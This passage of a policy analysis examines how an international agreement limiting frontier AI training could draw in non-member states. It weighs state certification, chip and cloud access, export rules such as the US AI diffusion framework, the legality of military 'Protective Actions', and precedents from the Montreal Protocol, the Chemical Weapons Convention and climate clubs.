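A list affects a state only after someone finds a fault. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that states instead demonstrate compliance up front. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify the states whose laws and enforcement met them. It would assess governments rather than individual companies or models, and would not cover military AI.

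Members would enforce the certificate through their own laws, by banning imports from uncertified states of goods that contain AI or whose supply chains use it. They could also stop selling those states specialised chips. An outside government would still be free to regulate AI as it liked, but its exporters would have a strong reason to ask for better rules, because the whole country's certificate would depend on those rules.

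Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to the US.

Certification could also let a state that regulates AI well buy AI chips from members, even if it can't join for political reasons or doesn't want to. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, members would normally refuse to sell chips to any non-member, however careful its laws.

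The main practical problem is how long assessments take. If the organization assessed 30 states a year, it would need about six and a half years to reach all 193 UN members. A country could lose its export markets only because the organization had not yet assessed it. The organization could avoid this by giving provisional certificates to states without large clusters and first assessing the few states with large clusters.

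*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the original proposal, develops parts of the idea. It concludes that states could check compliance with many AI agreements without speculative new technology, although some would need large investments first. No government has yet created a body that certifies other states' AI rules, so the effect of one on trade and on governments' behaviour can only be guessed at.

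### Members' own people and companies

A non-member's AI programme may depend on people over whom members have authority. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids members to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by providing controlled chips. It covers many kinds of assistance because a project can be split between countries. A company in one state might hire an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government would be responsible for its own part.

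MIRI describes these duties as applying to people and organizations wherever they go, so that a researcher couldn't escape them by moving abroad. The draft's wording is narrower, requiring member governments to stop prohibited research by anyone within their jurisdiction. A member's citizen who emigrated and worked for a foreign laboratory might not be covered.

Drafters could close the gap by requiring each member to apply the ban to its citizens everywhere. International law generally allows this. In October 2022, for example, the United States began requiring its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

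Few enough people are involved to make such a ban workable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They also want members to pay some of these people to do safer work, following the model of a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

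The ban would still not cover a non-member's own citizens, and a member could arrest an emigrant only if he returned or another government handed him over. Limits on teaching and publishing would also face court challenges. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether a similar rule for nuclear secrets violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

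### Sanctions, sabotage and the UN Charter

If a non-member works towards superintelligence anyway, Article XII of MIRI's draft allows members to take "Protective Actions", which can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, they must first try milder measures. Members don't have to take part, but according to MIRI they must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others. The legal status of these measures varies widely.

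| Measure | Usual legal position against a non-member |
|---|---|
| Visa bans | Lawful, because each state decides whom to admit |
| Trade restrictions and sanctions | Lawful unless they breach another treaty, such as the WTO's |
| Asset restrictions | Often lawful for private assets, but disputed for a central bank's reserves |
| Appeal to the Security Council | Lawful, and the Council can authorise anything up to military force |
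| Cyber sabotage | Generally unlawful without a special justification, and may count as force if it wrecks equipment |
| Seizing or destroying hardware on the state's territory | Force, which requires the state's consent, the Council's authority or a valid claim of self-defence |

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when it has no other choice and no time to deliberate, but few accept a right to strike at a danger that may arise later.

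Scher and colleagues base their case on Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, and that the threat could develop so fast that states would have to act in self-defence before it materialised. They add that governments will act against a danger this large whatever a treaty provides, so it is better to write down limits on what they may do. Under the draft, a state that acts must publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the threat has gone. They also think an open warning deters better than a vague one. A separate proposal for a coalition of middle powers makes a similar self-defence claim.

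But training a model is not an armed attack, and the draft would allow force long before anyone could show that an attack was imminent. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, members must assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. An outside state that repeated DeepSeek-R1's training run, which was four times the limit, could therefore face military action for breaking a rule it never accepted. Dozens of models have already passed that limit, and none has caused the catastrophe that is supposed to justify force.

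Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but they don't establish that such attacks are legal. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

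Under Article XII of the draft, members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. They can perhaps waive their own complaints, but they can't waive a non-member's. The clause could also endanger the rest of the agreement. Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, which is a rule that states may not depart from even by agreement. The ban on aggression is widely thought to be one. Article 44 of the Convention doesn't allow the other clauses to be saved in such a case, so a court that found Article XII in breach could strike down the training limits as well. Threats would also be useless for recruiting states, because Article 52 of the Convention voids a treaty concluded under an unlawful threat of force.

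The draft's review process is also weak. The Executive Council would judge each action after it is taken, but because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The website version acknowledges that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". The agreement would lose little without its military measures. States would keep whatever right of self-defence the UN Charter gives them, and members could still use sanctions and go to the Security Council. A veto there could leave members without a lawful way to stop a reckless project, which Scher and colleagues would consider unacceptable. But members cannot use their own treaty to give themselves authority over outsiders that the Charter withholds.

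### A model declaration of adherence

Most outside states will never come close to such a confrontation, and a better version of the MTCR's declaration may be enough for them. A state that adheres by making the declaration should gain less overall than it would as a member, so that it still has a reason to join. Suppose membership brings a state benefits worth 12 and burdens worth 10, while adherence brings burdens worth 7. If the benefits of adherence are worth 8, the state gains 1 by adhering and 2 by joining. If they are worth 10, it gains 3 by adhering, and even existing members would do better to leave and adhere.

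The state would accept the five points below in writing, as Article 35 requires, and could end them on 12 months' notice.

| The state promises to | In return, members |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep all training on its territory and by its companies within the limit, at first 10²⁴ FLOP | Certify its AI rules and keep their markets open to its AI services |
| 2. Declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and pass no chips on without permission | License the sale of an agreed number of chips each year |
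| 3. Admit inspectors to declared sites, and to others on request | Pay for the inspections if the state is poor, and impose no sanctions on mere suspicion before the inspectors report |
| 4. Forbid its companies and citizens to assist banned research anywhere | Give its researchers visas and places in joint safety projects |
| 5. Apply changes to the limits within 90 days, or explain in writing why it will not | Brief it before each vote, as they would an observer, and answer its proposals in writing |

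A state that broke one promise would lose the benefit in the same row until inspectors confirmed that it had fixed the problem. A state that rejected a tighter training limit, for example, would lose its certificate but could still buy chips under the second point. Members would need a separate rule for serious breaches, because a state that secretly trained a model far above the limit should not keep receiving chips.

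## Offering chips, cloud computing and AI models as a reason to join

An adherent under the model declaration could buy a set number of chips each year. A full member would expect a better offer. Members could give it chips, computing time in their data centres, access to finished AI models, money or technical help. In the participation test, all of these count towards the value of access (A), but only to the extent that outsiders can't get them. If every government can buy the same chips without joining, A is zero, however useful the chips are.

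| Offer | Keeping it from outsiders | Taking it back | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fairly easy while a few states control production, though smugglers get some through | Members can stop new sales, but delivered chips stay | The buyer resells them or leaves with them |
| Cloud computing | Easy if cloud companies check their customers | Immediate | Customers hide behind shell companies |
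| Use of models on the developer's servers | Easy for the newest models | Immediate | Misuse, for example in cyberattacks |
| Copies of model weights | Possible only until one copy leaks | Impossible | Theft and further copying |
| Money | Easy | Members can stop future payments | The recipient spends it on its own AI programme |
| Training and technical help | Fairly easy | Impossible, since people keep what they learn | The skills help a rival project |

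Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, so weights are hard to take back once shared. By contrast, a member can end cloud access in minutes. The offers that are easiest to withdraw are the safest for members to make but the least attractive to a government that fears losing them.

Cloud computing suits an agreement with training limits, because the chips stay where inspectors can watch them and the host can stop a training run that goes over the limit. Access to models is easy to restrict by country. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all closed to users in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in January 2025, according to GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.

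A state without access to the newest models can still download open models that are slightly behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that some open models trail the best closed ones by only about three months in certain capabilities. Access to the newest models therefore gives many users only a few months' advantage, but it matters much more to a government whose networks face attackers with the latest tools.

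### Proposals that tie access to safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech on nuclear energy, proposes three commitments for member states. They would hold their domestic frontier AI developers to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI widely, and keep high-risk systems away from non-members through export controls and better security. Benefit sharing would compensate states for what they give up under the other two commitments, and export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members that regulate. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

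O'Keefe wants the states that would receive the benefits, mostly poorer ones, to help design the offer from the start. They might choose cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He warns that some developing countries think the IAEA's similar programmes have fallen short, and that China may offer technology on easier terms. He also warns that a state could take shared chips or weights and then abandon the agreement.

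Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, focuses on chips and proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether governments applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards. A country found non-compliant could correct its rules and regain access.

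This offer has an advantage over most rewards because it needs constant renewal. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within a few years or even months. A state that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying, so it has a reason to keep complying. He proposes starting with a chip registry that needs reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

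Belfield expects complaints that the agreement would divide the world unfairly, as critics say the NPT does, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might object. The scheme would also encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, though he argues that existing export controls already do so.

In a report, GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. It accepts that governments could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. Sharing resources does the most for a state that wants its own AI industry, but it is also the most dangerous option. GovAI cites models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between a leader and a follower, which tempts the follower to race when it otherwise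 would not have. Sharing the proceeds avoids that problem but is hard to organise and does little for governments that want a say in how AI develops.

In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that a sharing programme may be redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in all, and the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. This benefits those countries but lowers the value of what an agreement can offer them.

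MIRI's draft relies on the right to buy and own chips at all. The notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe the freedom to make and possess chips without a "protective response" from other states as a positive incentive to join. Much of that incentive is relief from a threat and belongs under avoided penalties (P). Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would monitor their use. The notes suggest that members could also end these rentals, or cut non-members off from AI models, if they needed to apply more pressure.

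The proposals also differ in what a buyer may do with its chips. Belfield's agreement would let a certified state train frontier models, while MIRI's would let it run existing models but not start a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that wants chips mainly to build a national rival to ChatGPT would therefore gain almost nothing from MIRI's offer.

### The AI diffusion rule

The United States came closest to trying such a scheme in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework capped chip imports for most countries and offered to raise the cap for governments that gave security assurances.

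| Group | Who was in it | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Generally no licence, if buyers certified that they would follow the conditions |
| Middle | All other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences normally granted until the country reached its cap |
| Bottom | Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Licences normally refused |

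The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,832, so the cap allowed about 49,900 of them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

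A government could raise its chip cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. It didn't have to regulate AI developers or limit training. The rule was designed mainly to keep chips and the most advanced models from adversaries, so even if it had worked, it would have given little evidence about whether governments would accept limits on their own AI industries in return for hardware.

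Companies could get far larger chip allowances than governments. A data centre company that met strict security conditions could apply for an allowance in each country that did not count against the national cap. This allowance started at about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 in 2027, more than three times what a cooperative government could get for its whole country. The bureau set these figures to keep such companies about a year behind the largest clusters. An agreement meant to influence governments would do better to reserve the larger allowance for them.

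Under the rule, a company from the top group that held a worldwide authorisation could also place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that group. Members of an AI agreement could set a similar cap to limit how much of their hardware any one host government could seize.

The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but exempted open models. It placed no new limits on remote use, so middle-tier countries kept their access to American models over the internet.

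Nobody found out whether the offer would work, because the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The official list of governments that had earned a higher cap was still empty in late July, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Little can be concluded from the empty list, because governments had only four months to earn a higher cap and could see that a new president might cancel the rule.

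### Chips for the Gulf, and the rules now in force

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. It agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the same month it dropped the diffusion rule. In November it allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

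In July 2026 the United States went much further for the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the country's government agencies and approved companies import advanced AI chips without a licence. The approved buyers include eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved only until 6 April 2027. To stay approved after that, they must either become American companies or apply again. Other companies still need a licence or an approval of their own.

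Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that the Emirates had spent years lobbying for this, but earlier administrations feared that the chips would leak to China. The rule credits the country with building a working system of export controls. It also cites military cooperation, including help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It doesn't require the Emirates to regulate AI development. According to Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, the Emirates is the only country in its new, favoured group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes.

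The Emirati case suggests that a rich government will tighten its controls on resale and align itself with a supplier to get chips, but it provides no evidence that the same government would accept a training limit. It also shows how a supplier's other interests can override a common rule. If the United States had belonged to Belfield's agreement, it would have had to refuse to supply a military partner until an international agency had certified the partner's AI laws.

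Most countries now need no special deal to import advanced chips. The diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries, with a special arrangement for the Emirates, and for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed places, wherever those companies operate. Poland, which the diffusion rule would have capped at 50,000 chips, can import as many as it can pay for. Even for China, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allows officials to consider sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case.

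The US government also promotes AI exports through a programme to sell "full-stack" packages of American chips, models and software. The programme, set up by an order in the Federal Register (2025), aims to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

To use chips as a reward for joining, supplier states would first have to stop selling them freely to non-members. Most governments would see this as a penalty, even if the treaty called it a benefit of membership. All the suppliers would also have to restrict sales at the same time. If South Korea, for example, kept selling AI chips to everyone, members could offer only whatever advantage American chips had over South Korean ones.

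### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A government that gives up its own AI projects in return for access needs to know that the access will last. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave European bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*).

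The order covered Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5, and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that quickly separating Americans from foreigners would have been nearly impossible for such a widely used product. About two weeks later, the department restored access for a list of trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

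The European users had done nothing to cause this. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Other explanations in the Council on Foreign Relations' article are that the company had decided to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms firm, or that it was in a wider quarrel with the administration. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting close allies off from the models.

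The interruption was short, but earlier in June the same government had issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licences for AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned a voluntary framework for releasing models into a licensing system in practice. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the American approach is volatile and undercuts global safety and governance.

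In the ten-state example, a state gained 2 by joining, and access (A) made up 4 of its benefits. If the state expects to have access only half the time, A falls to 2 and the gain disappears. The loss may be greater, because a country that has rebuilt its public services around a foreign model can't easily go back. GovAI similarly argues that broken promises can leave a recipient more dependent and exposed than if it had never received anything.

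### Stockpiles, local hardware and joint ownership

The simplest protection is for a state to buy more chips than it needs, so that it could keep running for a few years if sales stopped. This is expensive, since 100,000 spare H100s would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices and lose value every month they sat unused. A large reserve is also what members would least like a departing state to have. Emergency copies of model weights would be cheaper. A neutral member could store them under guard and release them if a supplier cut off access without the other members' approval. However, the copies would soon be out of date, and a single theft would make them available to everyone.

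A state can also insist that the hardware be on its own territory. If a supplier then stopped sales, the existing chips would keep working, which would give the two governments time to settle the dispute. But Belfield describes chips that would need a regularly renewed digital certificate and would slow down or stop without it. Members would want that feature in case a buyer broke the rules. If the United States alone issued the certificates, a data centre in Warsaw would be no better protected against a cutoff than one in Virginia. Belfield mentions control by several parties as an option. Suppose five members held keys and any three could renew a certificate. Two governments could not then disable another country's chips by refusing to renew, but three could.

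Joint ownership is the most far-reaching offer. Abecassis and colleagues, in a plan associated with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, propose that "bridge powers" develop frontier models together. These countries have their own AI researchers, data and computing power, but too little of each to compete alone. They would share the costs and have guaranteed access to the results. Because the owners would have different interests, it would be harder for any one of them to cut off access for everyone else.

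The plan would be costly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. They rely on more than €20 billion of EU commitments and five planned European "gigafactories", data centres with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each of those chips counted as one H100-equivalent, the five would hold about 30% of the computing power that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. Newer chips will each count as more than one H100-equivalent, but OpenAI's computing power will also have grown by then.

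The plan looks stronger on people than on hardware. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure seems to overstate the advantage, because it includes people who left those countries for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

Joint ownership would not free the partners from American suppliers either, because the plan assumes that they can keep buying chips, most of which are American. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the plan, acknowledge that a partnership does not produce chips. They estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing power. New techniques let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of them at the scale of the largest models.

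Under an agreement with MIRI's limits on frontier AI, the partnership couldn't train the model it was founded to build. It would fit better with an agreement like O'Keefe's, which allows frontier development under common safety rules. Membership in the partnership could then be part of the reward for joining the agreement.

Whatever the hardware arrangements, the agreement should specify who may suspend access and on what grounds. O'Keefe suggests that states coordinating export controls may want procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members. The agreement could allow a suspension only after inspectors reported a breach and a majority of members voted for it, with a short exception for emergencies. Each supplier country would have to write the same rule into its own export law. An American president might still override the rule, but doing so would break a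 treaty and a statute, whereas in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department was enough.

### The same offer to two states

Two hypothetical states, Arland and Veland, each need 100,000 H100-equivalent chips. Arland makes none, and Veland makes 60,000. The agreement's members offer to sell each state up to 100,000 if it joins, and neither can import any otherwise.

If every chip is equally useful and 100,000 are worth 30, the offer is worth 30 to Arland but only 12 to Veland, which needs 40,000 more. In practice, a government uses its first chips for its most valuable work. Suppose the first 20,000 chips are worth 10, and the next four groups of 20,000 are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2. Veland's existing 60,000 chips are then worth 24, so the imports add only 6.

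| | Arland | Veland |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it would import | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Value of the offer (A) | 30 | 6 |
| Penalties avoided and extra safety (P + R) | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of complying (C) | 20 | 20 |
| Net result of joining | 18 | −6 |

A more generous offer wouldn't help. Under a cap of 50,000 chips, like the diffusion rule's, Arland would get a value of 21, and doubling the cap would add 9. Veland would gain nothing, because it wanted only 40,000 chips.

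Veland might value imports more if its own chips were expensive. If they cost $45,000 per equivalent and imported ones cost $30,000, it could save $900 million by replacing all 60,000. But it would then have to let its factories close or find other customers for them, and a government that remembered June 2026 would probably pay the extra to keep them running. The offer therefore appeals most to Arland, which would also suffer most if the members broke their promise, since it would lose 30 in a cut-off while Veland would lose 6.

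The members' offer also loses value as a state makes more of its own chips. If Veland raised its output to 80,000 while its needs stayed the same, the offer would be worth only 2. Refusing to sell to Veland in the meantime would give it more reason to build factories. Members that want to recruit a state with a growing chip industry should make their offer early, and they will probably need to add something that the state can't manufacture itself.

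## Using market access and trade penalties

A state that can build its own chip factories still needs foreign customers, so members could put pressure on a state like Veland by restricting its access to their markets. They could ban imports of the restricted product, which for frontier AI would mean the services of models trained outside the agreement. Or they could put a tariff on everything the state sells them. In the participation test, the loss either measure causes the outside state counts as a penalty it avoids by joining (P).

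An import ban also stops foreign companies that ignore the rules from undercutting companies in member states. A general tariff does little to help the member states' companies, but it can cost the outside state far more.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. It entered into force in January 1989. *Article 4*, published by the UN's environment agency, UNEP, sets out how members were to cut off trade with non-members.

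| What non-members trade | What members must do |
|---|---|
| The chemicals, as imports | Ban them from 1 January 1990 |
| The chemicals, as exports | Ban them from 1 January 1993 |
| Products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators | List them by 1992, then ban imports within a year of the list taking effect |
| Products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Study by 1994 whether an import ban is feasible |
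| Technology for making or using the chemicals | Discourage exports and refuse them new subsidies |

The 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol had applied the ban on exports to non-members only to developing members. In 1993 the members gave up on restricting imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, concluding in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible". Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with them.

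A state could escape these bans without joining if it submitted data and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the limits. In 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* provisionally exempted any non-member that declared full compliance and sent its data by 31 March 1993. According to UNEP, the members later extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had sent their data but were still ratifying the treaty's 1990 amendment.

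Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years. Under the schedule agreed in 1990, rich countries would stop making CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. A UNEP working paper had estimated the needs of existing members at about $120 million over three years, and those of India, China, Brazil and others at another $100–120 million. The members settled on $160 million for 1991 to 1993, to rise by $40 million if China joined and another $40 million if India did. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported the full figure of $240 million, a quarter of it from the United States. Britain also made part of its contribution conditional, offering at least $9 million, rising to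 $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

China announced in June 1991 that it would join, and the members raised the fund to $200 million (Hansard 1991, the record of the British Parliament). India joined a year later.

Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe the argument inside China's government over joining the Montreal Protocol. The State Planning Commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The chemical ministry feared for factories that had just opened. But the Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because members would not buy Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. China also imported 40% of the CFCs it used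 in 1991, so its supply was threatened by the ban on members' CFC exports to non-members, due in 1993. As a compromise, the ministries agreed that China would sign only once the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

The order of events roughly indicates how much each measure influenced China. The treaty included the grace period from 1987 and the import ban applied from January 1990, but China stayed out despite both. It ratified a year after the members created the fund, which Zhao and Ortolano call the dominant incentive. The trade ban probably mattered less, but it gave one ministry a reason to argue for joining, and without it the planners might have held out for more money. For smaller countries, the effects are hard to separate. According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, seventeen joined in the year after the London meeting, when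 the ban, the grace period and the promise of money all applied.

The same inducements worked much less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide the members added in 1992. Chinese farmers used it widely and had no commercially viable substitute. China couldn't get more money to test alternatives unless it ratified the amendment, but about a decade later it still hadn't ratified it because the agriculture ministry and the tobacco monopoly objected.

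Substitutes also kept the cost of the CFC limits fairly low. *To fix the hole* (Down To Earth, 2000) reports that in 1999 the fund granted India $82 million over ten years to end CFC production, although India had asked for $250 million and the World Bank had estimated the cost at $179 million. The largest sums came later, when the fund agreed in 2013 to pay China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, a milder group of chemicals, by 2030 (ACHR News, *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs*, 2013). Refrigerator makers could switch to another coolant, but a government that gives up training frontier models has no comparable substitute.

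### The chemical industry's reason to lobby

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, also restricts trade with states that have not joined it, and it sorts chemicals by how useful they are for peaceful purposes.

| Group | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin and chemicals with almost no other use | Forbidden from the start |
| Schedule 2: weapon ingredients with some commercial uses | Forbidden from 29 April 2000 |
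| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful and that nobody will resell them |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave governments time to join before their companies lost any sales. The threat of lost sales was enough to bring in the United States. The Senate put off a vote on the convention in September 1996, but Hungary then became the 65th state to ratify, which meant the convention would take effect on a fixed date whether or not the United States joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed outside. That was about 1% of American chemical exports, but the association campaigned hard for the treaty, even though inspectors would then visit its members' factories. The Senate approved the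 convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

President Clinton and many military leaders also wanted the treaty, so the industry wasn't the only influence. But its campaign shows how a trade limit can turn companies from opponents into allies. AI companies in outside states may well lobby against joining, as MIRI expects, but a company that earned a large part of its income in members' markets would have a reason to lobby for it.

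Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its restrictions on chemical trade with non-members. Their reasons concern their security and their rivals, and losing some chemical trade matters little by comparison.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Both treaties restricted trade in the dangerous product and things closely tied to it. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) examined a much broader penalty. In this proposal, members of a club agree on a minimum price that their polluters must pay for each ton of carbon dioxide, and they put the same percentage tariff on all goods from countries outside the club.

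He rejected tariffs based on the carbon in each product because they would miss most emissions. American coal power stations emit a great deal, for example, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region joins if doing so raises its national income, after counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. No region pays another to join. He also assumed that governments have amended trade law to allow the tariffs, and that outsiders don't retaliate. He combined four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100) with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%.

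| Carbon price | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | All |
| $50 | 2% | No stable group, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | No stable group, about 4 on average |

When the club's target carbon price was $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring every country in. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing the tariff stays the same, so at some point most countries prefer to pay the tariff. Their refusal to join also weakens the penalty, because fewer members are left to impose it. At medium tariff rates, the average global carbon price was lower when the club aimed for $100 than when it aimed for $50.

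In the model, about 70% of the incentive that tariffs give the United States to join the club comes from the right to tax imports from countries still outside it. With a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the country is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside, because joining spares it $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and brings in $36.7 billion from its own. A large buyer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business, and so pay part of the tax. The right to tax outsiders is worth much less if they can retaliate.

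### What retaliation does to a club

Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane*, used the same 15 regions as Nordhaus in a more detailed trade model and let outsiders retaliate with a tariff at the same rate. In Nordhaus's model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year by starting a club alone with a 2% tariff. In theirs, it would lose roughly $10 billion, and China would lose about $30 billion by starting one alone. When a club is small, its few members face tariffs from many outsiders. They do better by leaving, so having no club is always a stable outcome.

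Once the club passes a certain size, the effect reverses, because an outsider then faces tariffs from most of its customers. But in most of the cases Hagen and Schneider tried, adding tariffs to a club that was stable without them would have made it collapse. In a later version of the study, they found that a successful club needs both Europe and the United States.

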